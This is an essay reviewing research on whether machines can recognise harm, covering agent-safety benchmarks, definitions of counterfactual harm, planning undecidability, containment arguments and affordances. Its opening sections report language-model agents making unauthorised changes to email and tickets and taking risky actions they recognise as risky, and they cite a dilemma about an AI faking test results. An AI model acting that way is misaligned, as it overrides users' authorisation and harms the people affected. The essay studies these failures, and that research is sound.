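Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested all three abilities on the same 328 cases. They selected records in which a language model using simulated tools, such as email and file systems, had done something risky. To test knowledge, they briefly described a case to a model, such as an agent deleting files from a nearly full disk without checking whether they are important, and asked whether this was risky. To test recognition, they showed it the full record of the agent's actions and asked the same question. To test conduct, they put it in the agent's place just before the risky step and let it continue.

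The nine models the researchers tested recognised more than 98 per cent of the risks in summaries and an average of 78.2 per cent in full records, but they acted safely in an average of 13.3 per cent of cases. The following table gives the figures for four of the models, including how often they acted safely when the researchers added safety guidelines to the prompt or had a second copy of the model check each step before the agent took it.

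| | Knows the risk | Recognises it in a record | Acts safely | With safety guidelines | With a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The last column is the most informative because the checker was the same model as the agent. It had no extra information about what people object to, but it prevented many mistakes just by looking for them. The agents evidently had the information to avoid those mistakes and failed to use it.

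Some of the other figures need more caution. Every case in the knowledge and recognition tests was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100 per cent. The low conduct scores come from situations in which an agent had already gone wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. Another language model judged the conduct and passed an agent only if the agent got the highest of four safety scores. The tested models date from early 2025 or before.

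### New cases

The recognition test presents familiar risks in more detail, but Yudkowsky was more worried about cases that differ in kind from anything in the training data. In an example on Arbital, programmers teach a system the category "person" by labelling Alice, Bob and Carol as people and rocks, shoes and cats as not people. The system then comes across a human brain frozen in the hope of reviving it later. By most physical measures, a frozen brain is more like a rock than like Alice. Someone who cares about preserving life would still want the system to leave the brain alone until we know more, but the system could not learn this from the examples.

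A language model has an advantage here because its training data probably includes arguments about frozen brains. It may also be able to apply what people have written about coma patients or embryos to a case that nobody has described. This ability is harder to test than knowledge of familiar risks, because when a case is new enough, people have not agreed on an answer that researchers could check the model's against.

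People also disagree about which values should take priority in cases they understand well, and models reflect this disagreement. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions. In one, a system discovers that another AI has been faking test results, but exposing it would halt medical trials that are helping dying patients. Each action supports certain values, such as truthfulness or care. The researchers counted each choice as a win for the values behind it and ranked 16 values using Elo, the rating system used in chess.

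The leading models all ranked privacy first or second, but their rankings of care differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 put it in their top three, while GPT-4.1 ranked it tenth and Claude 3.7 Sonnet eleventh. In another dilemma, a student's essay contains a hidden plea for help about her home, and the system is instructed to mark only the technique. Of the four models, only Gemini and DeepSeek reported the plea to a human. All four presumably have the information that people worry about children in trouble, so the difference lies in how much weight they give it.

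The values that models stated were a poor guide to their choices. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy fourteenth out of 16 when asked to compare values directly, but first in the dilemmas. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. But the dilemmas were still questions about imaginary situations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them and decided which values each action supported, although human raters who checked 150 of them mostly agreed with its labels. The study shows that models give different answers to different kinds of question, and a model with real tools might behave differently again.

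### Acting within limits

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests the conduct of 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, without asking a model to judge what is bad. For each task, the researchers specify which changes the user has authorised, and a program compares them with the changes the agent made. For example, if the user asks for a reply to a customer's email, the agent may send the reply but may not add a comment to the company's internal ticket about the same problem.

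The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 38.8 per cent for tasks with ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4 per cent for tasks without this kind of ambiguity. In one ambiguous task, a user wants to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. Every agent had instructions to ask a question if a request was ambiguous, but many picked an email and sent it.

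General competence does not explain these mistakes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the user's goal in 88.1 and 87.6 per cent of runs, but made unauthorised changes in 7.5 and 23.9 per cent. Ignorance of human values doesn't seem to be the main problem either, since an agent can notice that there are two emails without a theory of what is good for people.

The benchmark avoids value-laden categories by replacing "bad" with "unauthorised", which a program can check because people decided in advance what each user had authorised. It measures whether an agent stayed within those limits, not whether anyone was worse off. The customer's support team might be glad of the extra comment even though it was unauthorised, and an authorised email might ruin somebody's career.

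Asking the user, as Arbital recommended, would deal with many of these cases, but agents may not learn to ask without examples of when to. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that none of its trained models learned to ask which contact the user meant when this was unclear in new tasks.

The idea of penalising large effects is still used in a more practical form. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes POLAR, a program that blocks an agent's actions if they would be hard to reverse. It also describes a common standard for connecting models to tools, which lets toolmakers label their tools "destructive" or "read-only". These labels are useful when an agent is about to delete a database, but less so when it is about to open a colleague's medical records, because reading the records doesn't change them.

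## If the goals are given, can a machine always work out whether an event helps or harms them?

If people give a machine a utility function that covers every outcome, it doesn't have to guess what they value and should be able to judge an event by calculation. Logics of emotion are a simple example. In 1988 Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins proposed a model in which people are pleased about events they find desirable in view of their goals. Logicians have since turned parts of the model into definitions that software can apply. Roughly, an event is desirable for an agent if it achieves one of the agent's goals or a step towards one, and undesirable if it undermines one. These definitions suit goals that an agent either achieves or doesn't, but they are less useful for judging a medicine that saves some patients and kills others.

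### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a hypothetical disease from which half of patients recover without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both treatments therefore have a recovery rate of 80 per cent.

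If a patient cares only about surviving, we can give survival a utility of 1 and death 0. Either treatment raises her expected utility from 0.5 to 0.8, so each has a goal-relative value of +0.3. But according to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1, because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it.

To capture this difference, they compare what happens to each patient with what would have happened to the same patient under a default action, which serves as the baseline. The expected harm of an action is

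Σ P(y, y*) × max(0, u(y*) − u(y)),

where y is the outcome of the action, y* is the outcome the patient would have had under the default action, and P(y, y*) is the probability of that pair of outcomes. Because of the maximum, only losses count. Swapping the two utilities gives the expected benefit.

The calculation requires a model of why patients respond as they do. Richens and colleagues assume three hidden traits that are independent of each other. Half of patients are robust and recover without help, 40 per cent are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to Treatment 2.

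A patient dies after Treatment 1 only if she is resistant to it and not robust. She would have died untreated too, so the expected harm is zero. Every allergic patient dies after Treatment 2, and half of them are robust and would have lived untreated, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Treatment 2 also saves more people who would otherwise have died, so its expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, compared with 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for Treatment 1.

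Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the action's expected utility minus the default's. Here, 0.3 − 0 and 0.4 − 0.1 both equal 0.3. Goal-relative value is therefore a net figure, so it can be the same for an action that harms nobody and one that harms many people.

A designer who wants a machine to avoid harm can subtract λ times the expected harm from the expected utility. Any positive λ makes Treatment 1 the better choice. If only Treatment 2 is available, it scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and doing nothing scores 0.5, so the machine should give the treatment as long as λ is below 3.

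*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a debate among statisticians about whether λ should be zero. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the standard rule, which is to treat a patient if the treatment raises the chance of recovery. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl want to give extra weight to the patients whom a treatment kills. A utility function that covers only survival and death cannot settle this debate, since both sides agree that survival is better.

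Giving extra weight to harm can make a practical difference. Richens and colleagues used a published statistical model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. In the model, a dose somewhat below the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90 per cent and the average improvement by only 2 per cent.

Avoiding harm also differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever happens, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. If the assistant maximises the average return minus some multiple of its variance, it never makes the trade, whatever the multiple. It either enlarges the investment or cancels it, because the trade leaves Alice exposed to all the ups and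 downs of the market. An assistant with a strong enough aversion to harm makes the trade, since Alice accepted those ups and downs herself and the trade can only leave her better off.

### What the recovery rates leave out

The figure of 10 per cent depends on allergy and robustness being independent. If all the allergic patients were robust, Treatment 2 would kill 20 per cent of patients, all of whom would otherwise have lived. If none of them were robust, it would kill no one who would otherwise have lived. The recovery rates would be the same in both cases, and no patient can both take the drug and go without it, so a clinical trial could not tell the cases apart by counting recoveries. Doctors would have to learn about the causes, for example by finding a test for the allergy and checking how allergic patients fare without treatment.

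Designers would not reliably solve the problem by scoring a death after Treatment 2 as worse than a death after Treatment 1. If the disease changed so that Treatment 1, instead of Treatment 2, killed patients who would have lived, but the recovery rates stayed the same, the machine would still prefer Treatment 1.

Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this for any score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Under mild assumptions, there is some change in how outcomes arise after which a machine that maximises the score chooses a needlessly harmful action, even if its designers retrain it. An action is needlessly harmful if another would have caused less harm without lowering expected utility. The theorem does not show that such changes are common, but it means that good behaviour in one environment cannot guarantee that a machine without a causal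 model will avoid harm in every other.

### Harmed compared with what?

So far the baseline has been no treatment. The same three traits give the following figures for expected harm with other baselines.

| What the doctor does | Baseline: no treatment | Baseline: Treatment 1 | Baseline: Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 16% | 0% |

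Only Treatment 2 is harmful compared with doing nothing. Compared with each other, the treatments are equally harmful, because each kills or fails to save 20 per cent of patients, four fifths of whom the other would have saved.

Richens and colleagues choose the baseline to fit the question. If clinical guidelines require a doctor to give Treatment 1 and she does nothing, the natural baseline is Treatment 1, and her inaction harms 30 per cent of such patients. For a passer-by with no duty of care, the natural baseline is doing nothing, so he harms nobody by not acting, although he may still deserve blame for failing to help. The patients want the same thing in both cases, but the baselines differ because we expect different things of doctors and passers-by.

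In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use a default utility as the baseline instead of a default action. They define an act as harming someone if the outcome's utility for her is below the default, and if performing that act rather than some alternative caused that outcome instead of a better one.

One of their examples is a customer who considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. American waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, so it is reasonable to treat receiving a tip as the default, and the customer therefore harms the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default is receiving none, so the customer does no harm, even though the money, the waiter's preferences and the chain of causes can all be the same as in the American case.

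Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default, and they regard this flexibility as an advantage. Two people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a dying patient by ending his life may agree about all the consequences but start from different defaults. Many such arguments seem to be of this kind. So even a machine with a complete list of the patient's goals cannot determine whether the doctor harmed him until somebody supplies a default.

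A machine that only has to choose between actions doesn't need a baseline, because it can calculate the expected utility of each action and take the best. It needs a baseline when somebody asks whether an action harmed a person, or when it is instructed to give harm extra weight.

### The heart attack and the cannonball

The definitions also differ on what it means to cause an outcome. Beckers and colleagues borrow an example in which Batman dies of a heart attack and, a millisecond later, a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. If we only ask whether he would have been better off without the heart attack, we must conclude that it didn't harm him.

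Beckers and colleagues avoid this by letting us hold some facts fixed when we imagine the alternative. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, he survives, so the heart attack caused his death.

They apply the same idea to the two treatments, with recovery as the default. Treatment 2 kills an allergic patient even if the disease would have killed her later, so it harms 20 per cent of patients instead of 10. Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent, the share who die after it but would have survived Treatment 2.

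One attraction of this analysis is that it can count doing nothing as harm. If the baseline is no treatment, a hospital that turned every patient away would harm nobody, which Beckers and colleagues find unacceptable when effective treatments exist. On their approach, the hospital would harm 46 per cent of patients, because half die untreated and at least one of the treatments would have saved 92 per cent of those.

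Richens and colleagues answer with a counterexample to the definition of harm that Beckers and colleagues propose. An officer has to decide whether to swim out to one of his soldiers, who is drowning. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If the officer had swum out and the first sniper had still not fired, the soldier would have survived, because the second sniper would not have fired either. On the proposed definition, the officer therefore harmed the soldier, even though nothing the officer could have done would have saved him.

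Richens and colleagues can also deal with the cannonball, but they have to choose which causal chains to include. They would count the heart attack's direct effect on Batman but exclude its role in preventing the cannonball from killing him. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the person building the model too much freedom. Both criticisms seem right. A machine can apply either definition, but people have to decide which one matches what they mean by harm.

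The model also has to list the available alternatives. In another case from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it in 8 seconds. Its manufacturer assumes a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the software has only two options, driving on or steering into the safety fence. It steers into the fence, which injures the driver, Bob, less severely than a collision would have. The manufacturer can say the only alternative was worse. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved round the stationary car and escaped unhurt. They disagree about whether "alert the driver" belongs in the model, and neither definition can settle that.

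### When there are too many possibilities to check

Even with everything specified, the definition that lets us hold facts fixed can take a lot of computation to apply. A model with 20 other yes-or-no facts has about a million sets of facts to consider holding fixed, and a model with 60 has more than a billion billion. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether harm occurred is DP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, a large family for which nobody has found a fast general method.

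They do not expect this to matter much, because most practical cases involve few variables. They also point out that the simpler question, whether the person would have been better off if the agent had acted differently, is much quicker to answer. Richens and colleagues are less optimistic, because even their model of a single drug has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, so nobody could check every combination.

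Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) examines the same difficulty in consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics, and concludes that most of the problems they pose become intractable in one way or another. A machine that has to follow any of these theories will usually need shortcuts, as people do.

### Finding the best plan

Whether an event helps an agent depends on how well the agent could do afterwards, so the machine has to find the agent's best plan. How hard this is depends mainly on how much the agent can observe and how far ahead it has to look.

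The easiest case is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows the current state. The machine can work backwards, first finding the best action in each state and its value when one step remains, then using those values to find the best action when two steps remain, and so on. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, this takes about 1,000 × 10 × 1,000 × 100 = 1 billion multiplications, because each action might lead to any of the 1,000 states. An ordinary laptop can do that in seconds. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that problems of this kind are tractable, meaning the time required grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

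The size of the problem here includes the full list of states, and a situation described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion of them.

Planning becomes harder when the agent cannot see which state it is in. A doctor treating a patient with an unknown disease has to choose each test based on all the earlier results. If every step has two possible results, there are more than a million possible histories after 20 steps, and a complete plan needs an action for each. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that when the state is hidden, working out how well an agent can do is PSPACE-complete, provided the number of steps is no larger than the number of states. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may take an impossibly long time, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class.

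Accepting a slightly worse plan does not necessarily make the problem easier. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that for several versions of the problem, probably no fast algorithm can guarantee even a near-optimal plan. In practice, programs often find good plans, but with no guarantee of how good they are.

If there is no limit on the number of steps, the problem can become undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can always determine whether some plan reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that this holds even in what looks like the simplest case, where the agent observes nothing and a plan is just a list of actions.

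A machine can try every list of one action, then every list of two, and so on, and calculate exactly how likely each is to succeed. This search will eventually find a good enough list if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever without ever showing that there is none.

### The rockfall

The theorem about planning implies a similar result about events. Suppose a caver has lost her lamp and wants only to get out alive. If she waits, rescuers will reach her with a probability of exactly 0.5. A rockfall then cuts her off from the rescuers but opens a way into a network of tunnels. Each move there has a random result, and she can't tell where she is.

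If getting out is worth 1 to her and failing is worth 0, her expected utility before the rockfall was 0.5. The rockfall is good for her if and only if some sequence of moves would get her out with a probability above 0.5.

We can design the tunnels to match any planning problem of the kind that Madani, Hanks and Condon studied. An algorithm that could always determine whether such a rockfall was good for the caver would therefore solve all those problems, which no algorithm can do. This is true even though the machine is given her exact goals, the layout of the tunnels and the probability of every result.

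The proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon also rules out approximate answers in some cases. It covers planning problems in which either at least one plan is almost certain to succeed or every plan is almost certain to fail, and no algorithm can always tell which. An algorithm that could always estimate the caver's best chance to within, say, 10 percentage points could tell these two cases apart, so no such algorithm can exist.

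These results depend on the caver having unlimited time. If her food will last for 50 moves, the machine can in principle check every sequence of up to 50 moves. The problem also becomes easier if she discounts the future. If each move of delay reduces the value of getting out by a tenth, an escape after 100 moves is worth less than 0.003% as much as an immediate one. The machine can ignore anything later and still estimate her prospects very accurately, although it may be unable to determine whether they are above or below a threshold if they are extremely close to it.

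We can also restrict the plans. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) covers agents that can remember only a small, fixed amount. Deciding whether such an agent can get its chance of reaching the goal arbitrarily close to certainty is NP-complete, so an algorithm can always find the right answer, though it may take a very long time. The same problem is undecidable for agents with unlimited memory.

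### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Madani, Hanks and Condon's theorem ultimately rests on the halting problem. Roughly, a good plan in their construction has to spell out, action by action, every step a particular computer program takes until it stops, and random checks by the environment catch mistakes. A good plan exists only if the program stops.

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) explain in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* why no program can solve the halting problem. Suppose program A could always tell whether a given program stops on a given input. We could then write another program, A′, that takes the text of any program B and uses A to find out whether B stops when given its own text as input. If B would stop, A′ goes into an endless loop; otherwise, A′ stops.

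If A′ stops when given its own text, then A must have reported that it would stop, but that report makes A′ loop forever. If A′ never stops, then A must have reported that it wouldn't, but that report makes A′ stop. Both cases are contradictory, so A cannot exist.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a much broader result about properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for all programs which ones have it.

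Suppose we had a reliable test for whether a program ever prints the number 7. To find out whether program B stops on a given input, we could write a program that first runs B on that input without printing anything and then prints 7. This program prints 7 if and only if B stops, so our test would solve the halting problem. Rice's proof uses the same method with other properties in place of printing 7.

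### Will this program do harm?

Englert and colleagues use a similar argument to construct a moral problem that no machine can always solve. In their example, a villainous engineer who claims to have repented has written the software for a railway switch, and she hands over the full source code. A robot has to hold her in custody if the software could ever direct a trolley onto a track where people are working, and release her if it couldn't. One choice is clearly right, and the code determines which.

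She also promises that her program always finishes in a time at most proportional to the length of its input. Englert and colleagues prove that the difficulty remains even though this promise rules out endless loops.

For any program B and input y, the engineer can write switch software that counts the length n of the signal it receives and then runs B on y for n steps. If B stops within those steps, the software sends the trolley towards the workers. Otherwise it leaves the switch alone. The software always finishes quickly, but some signal sends the trolley towards the workers if and only if B eventually stops on y. A robot that could always judge the engineer correctly could therefore solve the halting problem.

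In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues make a similar argument about a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. In the 2021 journal version, they imagine a program that first runs another program T on an input and then harms people. If running T is itself harmless, the combined program does harm if and only if T stops. Since no procedure can decide for every program and input whether the program stops, no procedure can decide for every program whether running it would harm anyone.

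The proof is valid, but the paper's title claims more than the proof supports. The argument never uses the program's intelligence, so it applies equally to vending machine software, yet people build safe vending machines. A theorem about all programs does not imply that any particular program is impossible to check. Containment also does not require a perfect test. A guard who runs only programs she can prove harmless will never run a harmful one, although she will reject some safe ones.

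*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) raises another objection, that Rice's theorem does not automatically cover traits such as being moral or contained. The theorem concerns what a program computes, while whether a machine does harm may also depend on its body and surroundings. A chess program that is harmless on a laptop might do harm if its moves controlled a crane. This is a good reason not to treat Rice's theorem as settling every question about machine behaviour. The objection does not weaken the argument about the robot and the engineer, because that argument specifies the switch and the workers and relies directly on the halting problem.

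### Checking the programs we actually use

Englert and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about the worst case and that the programs that defeat the robot may be rare and artificial. They add that "most programs" is surprisingly hard to define, because its meaning depends on how we encode programs.

A railway can avoid the worst case by restricting the software it accepts. Suppose it allows only controllers that read 20 yes-or-no signals and store 10 bits of memory. Such a controller has about a billion possible combinations of signals and memory, and a computer can check the result of each one.

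Limiting the running time is not enough, as the engineer's promise shows, because the dangerous signal can be arbitrarily long. Limiting the length of the input as well makes the problem decidable, but solving it may still be infeasible. There are about 18 billion billion 64-bit inputs, and testing a billion per second would take nearly 600 years.

A better method, which Englert and colleagues recommend, is for manufacturers to supply their software with a specification and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets it. Finding such a proof may take great ingenuity, but the manufacturer does that work, and the robot only has to check the proof, which is routine. The robot could then release any engineer whose proof is correct and refuse to install software that comes without one.

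Somebody still has to write the specification. "Never set the switch towards a closed track" is precise enough for a proof, but "never harm anyone" is not, because it requires a baseline and a model of everyone the railway might affect. A proof can guarantee that the trolley stays off the closed track without establishing whether the resulting delay harms a passenger on her way to hospital.

Without a proof, the railway can estimate the danger by testing. If 3,000 randomly chosen signals all produce safe results, the railway can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 signals are dangerous. This is useful evidence against accidental faults but much weaker evidence against sabotage, because a saboteur can program the software to misbehave only on a particular date or after a particular sequence of signals. Englert and colleagues mention the Michelangelo virus, which revealed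 itself only on certain calendar dates.

Englert and colleagues' theorem shows that no checker is right about every program, but a government can still choose not to deploy a weapon whose program nobody has managed to check. The theorem therefore doesn't excuse a massacre by an autonomous weapon. Englert and colleagues, who oppose such weapons, worry that a government might use it that way by calling the massacre a provably unavoidable error.

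### Valuing events without complete histories

The calculations so far derive the value of an event from the utilities of final outcomes. Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that preferences need not work this way.

Suppose an agent wants someone to press a certain button and does not care when. If utility is a function of the complete history of the world, it should be 1 for every history in which someone presses the button and 0 for every other. But if time has no end, no program can compute this function. A program that reads through a history can output 1 when it reaches a press, but it can never safely output 0, because a press may still come later.

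The preference is still perfectly intelligible. Demski recommends an approach that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed, in which an agent attaches values directly to events. Its values have to fit together according to the rule

V(A) = P(B | A) × V(A and B) + P(not B | A) × V(A and not B),

where A and B are any two events. The value of A is thus an average of its value if B also happens and its value if B doesn't, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each would be.

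Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.6 probability that someone eventually presses the button. It then hears that the owner plans to scrap the machine, and its estimate drops to 0.1. A press is worth 1 to the agent and no press is worth 0, so the expected value of its situation falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The agent can therefore call the news bad without examining any complete history. It could also start with rough values for many events and adjust them whenever it notices that they break the rule.

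This removes one obstacle, since an agent no longer needs a program that computes the utility of everything that will ever happen, but the agent's judgements can still be wrong. The caver might value the rockfall at 0.3, based on what she knows about caves, and all her values might be consistent with each other, yet some sequence of moves could get her out nine times in ten.

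## Can a machine recognise opportunities that nobody listed in advance?

The caver's problem was hard even though somebody had specified every tunnel, move and probability. Many real opportunities depend on a use for something that nobody has thought of yet. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, give the example of the swim bladder, an organ that helps fish control their depth. It probably evolved from the lungs of lungfish. Water got into a lung, and the combination of air and water turned out to be useful for sensing whether the fish would sink or rise. Anyone listing the uses of lungs before then would have missed this one.

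The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, the computer scientist Andrea Roli, and the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger argue that no algorithm can discover opportunities that nobody listed in advance. An algorithm here means any procedure that an ordinary computer could carry out, given enough time and memory.

### The argument in five steps

The psychologist James Gibson introduced the word "affordance" in 1966 for what an environment offers an animal, whether good or bad. A step affords climbing to a person but not to a tiny wheeled robot. *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) therefore treats an affordance as a relation between an actor, an object and an environment. Kauffman and Roli also include a goal, defining an affordance as a possible use of one thing to accomplish another, such as using an engine block as a paperweight.

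Their paper and Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, together make the following argument.

1. Opportunities are affordances, so they exist only relative to an agent's goals.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
3. The uses have no natural order, and nobody can deduce one from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight does not tell us that its corners can crack a coconut.
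4. An algorithm works by deduction from objects, properties and rules that somebody has defined beforehand.
5. An algorithm therefore cannot find a new opportunity. It can find only those that its definitions already imply.

Roli and colleagues conclude that computers will never have human-like general intelligence, and that organisms do some things no computer could.

### Uses without a list

Kauffman and Roli ask how many uses a screwdriver has. It can open a tin of paint or wedge a door. Tied to a stick, it can spear a fish, and the owner can rent out the spear for 5 per cent of the catch. They call the number of uses indefinite, because they reject any particular number and see no way to find out whether it is infinite. In 1265 nobody could have used a screwdriver to short-circuit an electrical connection, and nobody now knows what people will do with one in a thousand years.

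A program can often work without a list of every opportunity, though Kauffman and Roli are right that nobody could write one. For example, proteins are built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible chains of 200. Kauffman and Roli point out that the universe has not had nearly enough time to make each chain once, but a program can still calculate the weight of any of them.

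Kauffman and Roli could answer that chemists know the 20 amino acids, whereas the future uses of a screwdriver do not have names yet. But those uses keep multiplying largely because people keep finding new things to do, and a machine with a fixed goal can ignore most of them. A robot that has to open a coconut does not need to know about fish or paint. It only has to find one thing within reach that would break the shell.

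It is also true that one use of an object cannot be deduced from another, but people usually work out uses from the object's properties. An engine block is heavy, so it can hold down papers, and it has hard corners, so it can break coconuts. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could discover the second use if it were given the facts that the block has rigid, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They deny that this discovery would be new, because the facts already implied it. By that standard, a person who knew the same three facts and put them together for the first time would not have discovered anything new either.

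### Set theory and undecidability

Kauffman and Roli also claim that set theory, and any mathematics based on it, cannot describe how new affordances emerge. An axiom of set theory states that two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. Nobody can prove whether the uses of a screwdriver are the same as the uses of an engine block, so Kauffman and Roli conclude that this axiom fails for uses.

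However, the axiom concerns what makes two sets identical, not whether anyone can find out. Consider the set of whole numbers n above 2 for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. For more than three centuries, nobody could prove whether it had any members. In the 1990s Andrew Wiles proved that it has none, so the set had always been empty.

Kauffman and Roli add that uses have no order, so we cannot construct the number series from them. But oranges have no order either, and we can still count them. *Towards a logic of affordances* defines affordances mathematically using rough sets, which separate the things that certainly belong to a vague category from those that only possibly do. This does not refute Kauffman and Roli, who accept that mathematics can describe organisms at a given moment and deny only that it can describe later affordances in advance.

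Their argument also differs from the undecidability proofs about planning and halting, which concern precisely defined questions that have a right answer in every case. If the uses of a screwdriver do not form a well-defined set, no such proof can apply to them. No algorithm can find them all, but people can't either, so this does not distinguish computers from people. If the uses do form a well-defined set, the claim that no algorithm can recognise its members needs a proof, and neither paper gives one.

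Roli and colleagues compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. We can always extend a model of an organism to include a new behaviour, but we will never reach a model that includes every behaviour. The comparison is suggestive, but Gödel's proof is about exactly specified formal systems, and Roli and colleagues have not specified theirs.

In the published peer review of *The World Is Not a Theorem*, a reviewer asked whether the obstacle lies in what we can know or in reality itself. Kauffman and Roli answered that it lies in reality, because possibilities are real. But their argument about identical sets depends on what people can prove. And when they discuss Laplace's imaginary intellect in the paper, which knows the position of everything and can calculate the whole future, they reply that they mean what is impossible for humans.

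### What the designers fix in advance

Everything a program does follows from its code and its inputs. Roli and colleagues apply this to machine learning. Nobody gives a learning system an explicit list of concepts, but people choose its data, the variables it works with and the score it is trained to improve. In their view, a chess program that surprises its opponent shows only that the opponent could not follow the calculation.

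Some of these choices restrict a program more than others. Roli and colleagues describe a puzzle that looks like algebra but is solved by counting the closed loops in the shapes of the digits, so an 8 counts as two, a 6 as one and a 7 as none. They use it to show that people solve problems by changing perspective. A program that receives the 8 only as a number cannot find the solution, because it has no information about the shape. A photograph of the puzzle would give it that information, even if the program's designers specified only the grid of pixels and never thought about loops.

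A fixed set of symbols can describe a great deal that nobody has thought of. Kauffman and Roli mention Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library, which contains every possible book of 410 pages. Some of its books give clear instructions for uses of a screwdriver that nobody will discover for centuries. The hard part is telling those books from the gibberish. Kauffman and Roli stress that a book has meaning only for a reader, but we can also check instructions for opening coconuts by following them and seeing whether the coconut opens.

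The computer scientist Joyce Chai and Peter Railton, the philosopher who invented Lonnie-Plus, call it increasingly out of date to think that algorithms can yield only what people put into them (*Agency in Humans and AI*, University of Michigan working paper, 2025, updated July 2026). One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It made entirely new moves, and according to its developers it played better as they removed human input.

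AlphaZero is good evidence that a program can find methods its designers did not know. But Roli and colleagues already allow for new combinations of known elements. They compare a program's possibilities to Lego bricks, which have fixed shapes but can be combined in endless ways. Once people can also cut and tape the bricks, nobody can list all the possible pieces. Chess is like the original bricks because its rules fix every legal move, whereas a robot in a kitchen faces possibilities that nobody can list in advance.

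### The robot and the coconut

Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and whose only tool is an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. Moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it would have no way of knowing that these properties matter more than the fact that the block can slide to the left. It may also have to tilt the block, pick up the coconut and strike at the right angle, with no sign of progress until the shell cracks.

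An invented example shows how much depends on that last assumption. Suppose the robot has ten possible moves and only one sequence of four solves the problem. Trying all 10,000 sequences at one a minute would take about a week. If the solution takes ten moves, trying all 10 billion sequences would take about 19,000 years. But if the robot can tell after each move whether it has made progress, and can undo its mistakes, it needs at most ten attempts per move, or 100 altogether.

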